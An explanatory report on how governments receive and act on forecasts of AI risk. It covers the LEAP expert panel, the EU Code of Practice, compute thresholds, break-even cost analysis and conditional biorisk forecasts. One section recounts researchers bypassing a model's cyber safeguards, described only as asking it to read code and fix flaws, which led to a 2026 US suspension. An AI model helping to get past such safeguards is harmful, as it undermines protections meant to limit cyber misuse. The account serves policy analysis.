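# How officials use forecasts of AI risk, and why they discount forecasts they distrust

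## AI risk forecasts and how officials receive them

An AI risk forecast is a stated probability that a defined harm from artificial intelligence, or a capability that could cause such a harm, will occur by a given date. For example, a forecast might give a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. "AI could be dangerous" is not a forecast in this sense, because no later event could show it to be right or wrong. Research institutes, academics and people at AI companies now often publish such forecasts, and governments have to decide whether and how to act on them.

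Most of the harms that AI risk forecasts cover have never happened, so nobody can work out their likelihood by counting past cases. The forecasters also disagree with one another. Officials have seen confident predictions fail in other fields too, which gives them a defensible reason to disregard AI forecasts.

### The LEAP panel

The 62% figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the national population.

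The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave of questions, on risk, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave the major harm event a 62% probability by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2035, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems.

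Fifty deaths is a fairly low threshold; a single airliner crash can kill more. The panel also considered a global catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. LEAP asked about this catastrophe under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The table also includes the experts' figures with no scenario assumed, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

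| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow and rapid figures are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated policy or development occurs. Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030, though from a tiny base. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists both explained the increase by saying that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the scenarios describe the pace of AI, which a government doesn't set directly, so the table doesn't show officials how a licensing law would change the 10% figure.

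Other risk forecasts in the wave also rose with the speed of AI progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and roughly 30% in the slow one. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion in the rapid scenario and $46 billion in the slow one. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 in the rapid scenario.

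The risks of AI do not make slow progress clearly preferable. The next wave of LEAP asked experts about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that they expect 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

### What exactly the number measures

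Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how forecasters define the harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years. This appears to contradict LEAP's estimate of 0.3% by 2030.

Much of the gap between the MIT and LEAP forecasts comes from how they define the event. The MIT researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a "civilizational" scale, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). LEAP uses the same $100 billion for its *lesser* event. Multiplying LEAP's 62% by the one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 gives about 15%, which is close to the MIT figures. This is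 a rough estimate because medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply. The MIT figure also applies to each kind of risk separately, while LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths from any AI cause, so the MIT experts are probably still more pessimistic. But an official who reads "10%" in one briefing and "0.3%" in another is looking at forecasts of very different events.

A precise definition can also exclude events that a casual reader would count. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The order didn't meet LEAP's definition because Anthropic had already released the models.

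Someone writing a briefing note could also mistake a predicted vote share for a probability, as the institute itself once did. In an earlier wave, it asked what share of LEAP panellists would say, in December 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected in comments on *Introducing LEAP* that the two are different, since a candidate heading for 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording.

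### Best estimates and calibration

Forecasts often reach officials only as a best estimate, the single figure or future that the forecaster considers most representative. For LEAP, this is usually the median, with half the answers above it and half below. The median is a sensible summary, but it doesn't show how widely the answers vary. For example, the median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the top quarter of experts expected 50% and the bottom quarter 10%. Two officials with quite different plans could each find experts whose forecasts support them.

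Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If she is well calibrated, the events she gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it happens, so a single outcome is weak evidence about her calibration. Judging calibration takes many resolved questions, and so far there are none about AI catastrophes.

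In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. This is a fair complaint about lone figures. One person's 10%, posted without a method, gives an official very little to check, which feeds distrust. LEAP at least collects written reasons and asks many questions that will be answered within a few years. Still, its 10% by 2100 is also a judgement rather than a measurement, though pooling many experts' views may improve it.

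### How forecasters arrive at a number

Expert panels such as LEAP ask people who know the field. The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Panels draw on direct knowledge, but the wording of a question can shift their forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar but also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

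In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities on many questions, and the organisers score them as the answers come in. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The two groups still disagreed about the risk from AI after months of structured discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But a good general record doesn't guarantee accuracy about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most of all.

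In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Other platforms, such as Metaculus, score forecasters on accuracy instead. Forecasts on both change quickly in response to news. On Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Markets do worse on distant questions, partly because traders must tie up their money until the outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a rich participant can more easily move prices in a market with little trading.

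Trend models project measurable quantities into the future. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020, estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match a benchmark such as the brain's estimated capacity. Its original median date for transformative AI was around 2050; versions using newer data give a date around 2030. These models mostly forecast capabilities, so estimating the probability of harm takes another step.

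Risk models are meant to supply that step by calculating a risk estimate from stated assumptions and data. The analyst maps the chain of events from a hazard to a harm, then assigns a probability to each event. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a group attempts a certain attack in a given year, a 50% chance that AI then gets the group past the technical obstacles, and a 20% chance that the attack succeeds after that. The yearly risk is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%. Real models have many more branches. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from a first failure. A Bayesian network shows which events make others more or less likely, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives.

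A forecast that sets out a chain of events appeals to officials because a sceptic can point to the link she doesn't believe. Such a forecast is hard to build for AI because nobody can list the ways a general-purpose system might fail in an open-ended environment, as engineers more or less can for a reactor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

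In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. The median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the LEAP experts' figures. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds, including conditional forecasts.

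### Predict-then-act and the case against it

The natural way to use a forecast is to settle on a best-estimate prediction and then choose the policy that does best if it is right, an approach policy analysts call predict-then-act. Suppose a government decides that slow progress is the most likely future and builds its AI safety programme around the 2% risk that LEAP's experts assign to that scenario. If progress turns out to be rapid, the same programme will have to deal with a risk that those experts put at 10%, with less time to react.

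Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) wrote *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a short brief from RAND, an American policy research organisation, on a method called robust decision making. They accept that predict-then-act works well when predictions are "accurate and uncontroversial". Otherwise, they argue, it encourages either gridlock, where the parties fight over projections and never get to the options, or overconfidence, where they pick a plan that fails once the future departs from the forecast. They also warn that decision-makers, knowing that predictions are often wrong, may discount or ignore analysis they need. Discounting here means giving a forecast less than full weight, not valuing the future less than the present, as in economics.

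The brief is about decisions under deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to results. LEAP's answers show disagreement on both. Experts and the public are 27 percentage points apart on the major harm event. The forecasters also disagree about how governments would react to early disasters. Some expect such warnings to bring protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, and others don't count on it.

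The brief's claim plausibly applies to AI, but the brief doesn't test it there. It dates from 2013, before the present debate, and its worked cases are a Californian water plan and federal terrorism insurance. It also argues for a method that RAND applies, and it doesn't count how often predict-then-act ends in gridlock, overconfidence or neglect. Nor does it explain when to expect each of these. That matters because overconfidence and neglect are opposite dangers, and an official who ignores a forecast can hardly stake a plan on it. Discounting isn't always a mistake, either. If predictions in some field are often wrong, giving them less than full weight is sensible.

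Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND but writing about AI, offer a rival explanation for why forecasts go unused. They say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how their choices would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would lower it to 10%. If they are right, an official could have no use for a forecast even while trusting it completely.

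## Where forecasts enter government decisions about AI

Governments can get probability estimates of AI risk from advisory reports, or from companies that must by law estimate risk and report the results. Governments also act on proxies for these probabilities, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or a demonstration of what it can do. In the cases below, the proxies influenced decisions more than the probabilities did.

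### Advice: the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on the science of AI risk. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in it that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and that over 100 AI experts contributed. The independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content, so governments couldn't remove findings they disliked.

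According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report sets out scenarios and forecasts for decision-makers and draws on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still share one account of the evidence. But the forecasts are also not tied to any policy option, which Sarma and colleagues see as one reason why officials underuse forecasts.

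The report's stated aim, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2026) quotes, is to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises the problem, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little carries its own risks. This summary doesn't include a rule for deciding when to act. How much evidence is enough depends on the measure. A forecast too unreliable to justify a ban might easily justify paying for more tests.

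The Federation of American Scientists' briefing for US policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, approaches the same trade-off through questions to put to anyone who proposes a policy. One is what evidence the person relies on. The briefing lists expert forecasts as one of six kinds, alongside benchmarks, deployment history, historical analogies, adoption trends and measured impacts. Another is whether the evidence that would change the person's mind will arrive before the chance to act has gone. For forecasts of catastrophe by 2050, most of that evidence will come too late, so an official who wants to see whether those forecasts were right before trusting the forecasters has in effect decided to wait.

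The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations for governments to adopt or reject, so it is hard to trace any government decision to a forecast in it. The report may well have shaped what officials worry about, but that kind of influence leaves little record.

### The EU's duty to estimate risk

The EU asks AI companies for risk estimates and connects them to a decision. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models on the market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.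 They must also look for others. The main things they have to estimate, forecast and compare are these:

| What a company must produce | Form it can take | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of when it will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that its models have reached | A range of dates or a probability distribution, with assumptions and uncertainties | Goes into the company's safety framework |
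| An estimate of the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk | Numbers, a matrix, or words such as "moderate" | Informs the judgement of whether the risk is acceptable |
| Criteria for an acceptable risk, normally a set of tiers | Measurable tiers that describe what a model can do; risk estimates are an optional addition | Settles whether the company may go on developing, selling or using the model |

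The forecast in the top row can be an AI risk forecast. As a hypothetical example, a company might write that it sees a 60% chance of having a model within a year that can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. The company can draw on surveys and on forecasts it makes jointly with competitors. The forecast can also oblige a company to act before anything has gone wrong, because signatories must take measures when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The Code doesn't attach a probability to "reasonably foresee", though, so two companies with the same forecast could reach different conclusions about whether they have to act.

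A company's estimate of harm needn't include a number. The company may rate a high-impact harm as "unlikely" in a matrix, and a reader can't tell whether that means 1% or 20%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies then compare their risk estimates with the predefined tiers. The Code's wording is looser. Companies must take their estimates into account, but the tiers have to describe capabilities, and companies don't have to set a maximum probability of disaster. If a tier is the ability to break into a well-defended network, a test shows whether the model has reached it. The decision can then rest mostly on the test result, even under a rule that calls for probabilities.

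Companies must also leave a safety margin that allows for tests that understate a model's abilities, safeguards that fail, and possible limits of the assessment. As an example of what to consider about those limits, the Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which comes close to requiring companies to consider their own calibration. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

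So an estimate can change a release, but the company makes the estimate, chooses the criteria and decides whether to release. The Commission's AI Office receives the company's safety framework within five business days of its adoption. It receives a report on each model, with the risk estimates and the reasons for going ahead, by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore first read the estimate when customers can already use the model, though they can still intervene then. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists saw the Commission's enforcement powers under Article 93 of the Act, which took effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible route to an official restriction on a release. Companies have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where necessary, so outsiders can't easily tell whether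 a stated probability has ever delayed a model's release.

The figures are also hard to compare. Signatories must use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define them. They also note that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, doesn't specify a method either. An official who receives "moderate" from one company and 2% from another can't tell which model is more dangerous.

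Competition may also loosen the criteria. In July 2026 signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to proceed because a rival has already released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wants such clauses reserved for exceptional circumstances. The clauses have some logic, since a second company adds only a little danger by selling a dangerous ability that anyone can already buy. But a company that relies on one compares its estimate with a limit that depends on the least careful competitor, rather than with a fixed limit.

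### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

These duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The company calculates the total and notifies the Commission if it exceeds this threshold, so nobody has to estimate a probability to decide which models are covered.

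Lawmakers use computing power as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Since lawmakers have already made that judgement, officials can apply it without believing anyone's forecast, which is an advantage when forecasts are in dispute. A company could argue for months about whether its model is dangerous, but it would have much less room to dispute the number of operations used to train it.

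A fixed threshold also goes out of date. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that the threshold covered all of the most advanced models when the Code appeared. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter were already worried that it would soon cover far too many others. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, and look at thresholds based on capabilities. The forecast they use to argue for revising the rule is about how many models will pass the threshold, not the probability of harm.

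The threshold can also miss a dangerous model built with less computing power. The European Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, and in its guidance on AI agents it names autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed combining capability tests with safety benchmarks. These approaches should track danger better than a count of operations does, but they bring back some of the judgement the count was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to choose the tests and the passing score.

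### Demonstrated capability: US policy in June 2026

The US government has chosen to base its own threshold on tests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence.

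A test result can therefore change who sees a model first, and for how long. The definition doesn't include the likelihood of an attack, which doesn't seem to have determined the length of the access period either. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, so the final 30 looks like a compromise.

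Ten days after the order, the government took much more drastic action against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week (Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026).

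On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. This second test sets no numerical threshold, and officials decide what risk is unacceptable. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and Dong (2026), summarising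 its report in Chinese, notes that Lutnick cited the law without giving specific reasons for the restriction.

Anthropic and administration officials describe the evidence very differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests showing that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. According to administration officials cited in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered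 export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Both sides have an obvious interest in their own version, and the size of the risk depends heavily on which is right. In the invented attack from the previous section, a test of a model's abilities bears on only one probability, the 50% chance that AI gets the attackers past the technical obstacles. If attackers without Fable could turn to another model that gave them a 48% chance, withdrawing Fable would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.96%. If Fable had abilities that no other model had, withdrawing it could cut the risk by far more. Officials can't tell which is true from a demonstration that a bypass works unless someone runs the same test on the alternatives.

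It isn't clear that the bypass persuaded the government to impose the controls. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to them, and that its conduct had created a lack of trust. A source close to the company replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. According to several sources, officials had told the company that they would use this release to try out the June executive order for the first time. Others suspected that the government was singling the company out, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that suspicion and notes that the government had published neither the export-control order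 nor its reasons. The government still hadn't published either when the controls ended, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

The sequence of events suggests that a demonstration of capability started the process. The public record doesn't show how much weight Lutnick gave to the demonstration and how much to the quarrel with the company. None of these accounts includes a probability of harm.

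Tests played a more visible part in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The 99% figure measures how often one known technique fails, not the chance that someone finds another or that an attack succeeds.

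The test results don't fully explain the reversal either. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is odd that the government had to switch the model off while the company built new ones. Government testers had also worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, but this didn't prevent the dispute.

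Officials had no standard, agreed beforehand, for how serious a bypass has to be before they act, and a company can hardly prepare for a test without knowing what result would get its model banned. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could get hold of it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure.

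Some LEAP panellists had anticipated this pattern. Those who expected a formal restriction on a release to come late argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom stop its publication, and that voluntary restraint by companies would replace state action. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a formal restriction by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A government that can get a delay by asking has less need to order one, so a forecast of formal orders may understate how often officials affect a release.

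### What officials make of the forecasts

These documents show what officials received and what they did, but rarely what they thought of a forecast. In a related study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts on AI technology and policy to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might make an AI catastrophe less likely. The experts were unsure about most of the measures, and over three rounds in January and February 2025 they became more sceptical that most were feasible. They rated voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

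The study can't show whether a legislator would believe a forecast of "10% by 2100", because its participants weren't officials and were judging remedies. It does show that she could be in an awkward position, with one panel of experts telling her that the risk is serious and another doubting most of the things she might do about it.

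## Working out what a probability implies for a policy

To choose among remedies, that legislator needs to know how much each one would lower the risk and whether the reduction is worth the cost. A short calculation can help, and sometimes it gives the same answer whichever forecast she believes.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L. The expected loss is p × L, so a 5% chance of losing $100 billion counts as an expected loss of $5 billion. Now suppose a measure costs C and lowers the probability from p to q. Without the measure, the government expects to lose pL. With it, the government pays C for certain and still expects to lose qL. The measure is worth taking if C + qL is less than pL, which rearranges to:

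p − q > C / L

The ratio C/L is the break-even probability. If a measure costs $1 billion and the harm would cost $100 billion, the measure has to lower the probability of the harm by more than one percentage point to be worth its cost. The rule assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who minds a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as much as a certain loss of $1 billion.

A policy's value as prevention depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A law that would leave a 60% risk at 60% has no such value, while a 2% risk can justify a large programme that would remove most of it. The level of risk matters mainly because it limits how much risk a policy can remove.

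An official who doesn't trust any estimate of the benefit can also use the rule to work out how large the reduction would have to be to justify the policy, then judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible. Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, has suggested this kind of break-even analysis since 2003 for benefits that agencies can't quantify. The White House budget office issued a revised version in 2023, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

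### A worked example

In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, and the public gave 35%. To compare these forecasts with an annual budget, an analyst has to convert them to yearly chances. If the chance r is the same every year from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, a period of 24.5 years, the probability of no event in that time is (1 − r)^24.5. This probability is 38% on the experts' forecast, which makes r about 3.9%, and 65% on the public's, which makes r about 1.7%.

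Assuming that the chance is constant over time is a simplification, but it implies that if the event happens by 2050, there is about a 50% chance that it happens by the end of 2035, which is close to what the experts said.

Now suppose that the event would cost $100 billion and that a measure removes a quarter of the risk each year.

| | Experts' forecast | Public's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the event | 3.9% | 1.7% |
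| Reduction from the measure, in percentage points | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Expected saving per year | $0.97 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Is it worth $0.3 billion a year? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it worth $0.7 billion a year? | Yes | No |
| Is it worth $2 billion a year? | No | No |

The disagreement between experts and the public changes the decision only if the measure costs between $0.44 billion and $0.97 billion. Both groups can support the measure if it costs less than that, and both should reject it if it costs more. Under the public's forecast, a $2 billion measure wouldn't be worth its cost even if it removed the risk entirely.

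People may also disagree more about how well a policy would work than about the size of the risk. The experts' yearly figure is a little over twice the public's. But if two advisers agree on the risk, and one thinks a rule would remove half of it while the other thinks it would remove a twentieth, their estimates of the harm prevented differ tenfold. Given how doubtful Romanosky's panel was about most legal remedies, a gap that large is easy to imagine, and better forecasts of the harm wouldn't close it.

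The $100 billion is the least certain number in the example. Under LEAP's definition, an event that kills 50 people also qualifies, even if it does little other damage. US agencies value a prevented death at about $10 million, as does *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). At that value, 50 deaths would count as a loss of $0.5 billion. If the typical event were that small, the measure would save about $5 million a year on the experts' forecast, not $1 billion. An event could also cost far more than $100 billion. The choice of L can therefore matter much more than the choice between 62% and 35%.

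The example also leaves out risk aversion. Householders pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because losing the house would be much worse than paying the premiums. A government may likewise reasonably spend more than the expected loss to guard against one large enough to damage the whole economy. Irreversible harms deserve extra weight too. But any benefits of AI that a measure delays count against it, such as the fall in deaths from disease that LEAP's experts expect from rapid progress.

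### Forecasts with and without a policy

The assumption that a measure removes a quarter of the risk was arbitrary. To replace it with an estimate, an official needs two conditional forecasts of the risk, one assuming the government adopts the measure and one assuming it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend organising forecasts around conditional questions of this kind.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT survey of 272 experts. They estimated a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, if organisations and governments add no further safeguards. With "pragmatic" mitigation, the estimate fell to 12%, according to MIT Sloan. That is a large reduction, but the experts were not given a single list of measures to assess, so the survey doesn't identify a package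 that a legislature could pass, a budget office could cost, or a minister could adopt and expect to get 12%.

A study of biological risk comes closer to what an official needs. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The forecasters estimated the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about what large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) could do and what safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these medians for the experts in its summary:

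| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include measures against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into giving help its developer has blocked. Companies would also have to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so users couldn't download them and remove the protections. Firms that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to check their customers and orders.

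If AI gives half of non-experts this ability, the package lowers the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, so the package would be worth up to $8.5 billion a year. If an official thinks there is only a 20% chance that AI will spread the ability this widely, and ignores any benefit the package would have otherwise, the value falls to $1.7 billion a year. She also can't tell from the 0.4% how much of the reduction comes from screening, which is probably much cheaper than a ban on downloadable models.

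A conditional forecast can also mix the effect of a policy with the reasons for adopting it. A forecaster asked to assume that governments have made screening compulsory may also infer why they did so, perhaps because of a serious scare. The question's author can reduce this problem by asking her to hold everything else fixed, but it is hard to know how well forecasters manage that.

There is some reason to doubt the conditional figures in this study. Most of the participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' own answers then implied a risk of around 1.5%. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a different group of 77 forecasters, surveyed after August 2025, gave a median of only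 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The later group contained more generalists, so the two medians aren't strictly comparable. But people may also raise their estimates more when a question presents a test result as a dramatic event than when they see the result in the news. If so, the table's figure for the benefit of safeguards is probably too high as well.

### When it pays to wait for better information

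Parry and colleagues surveyed the later group about a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to finish the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

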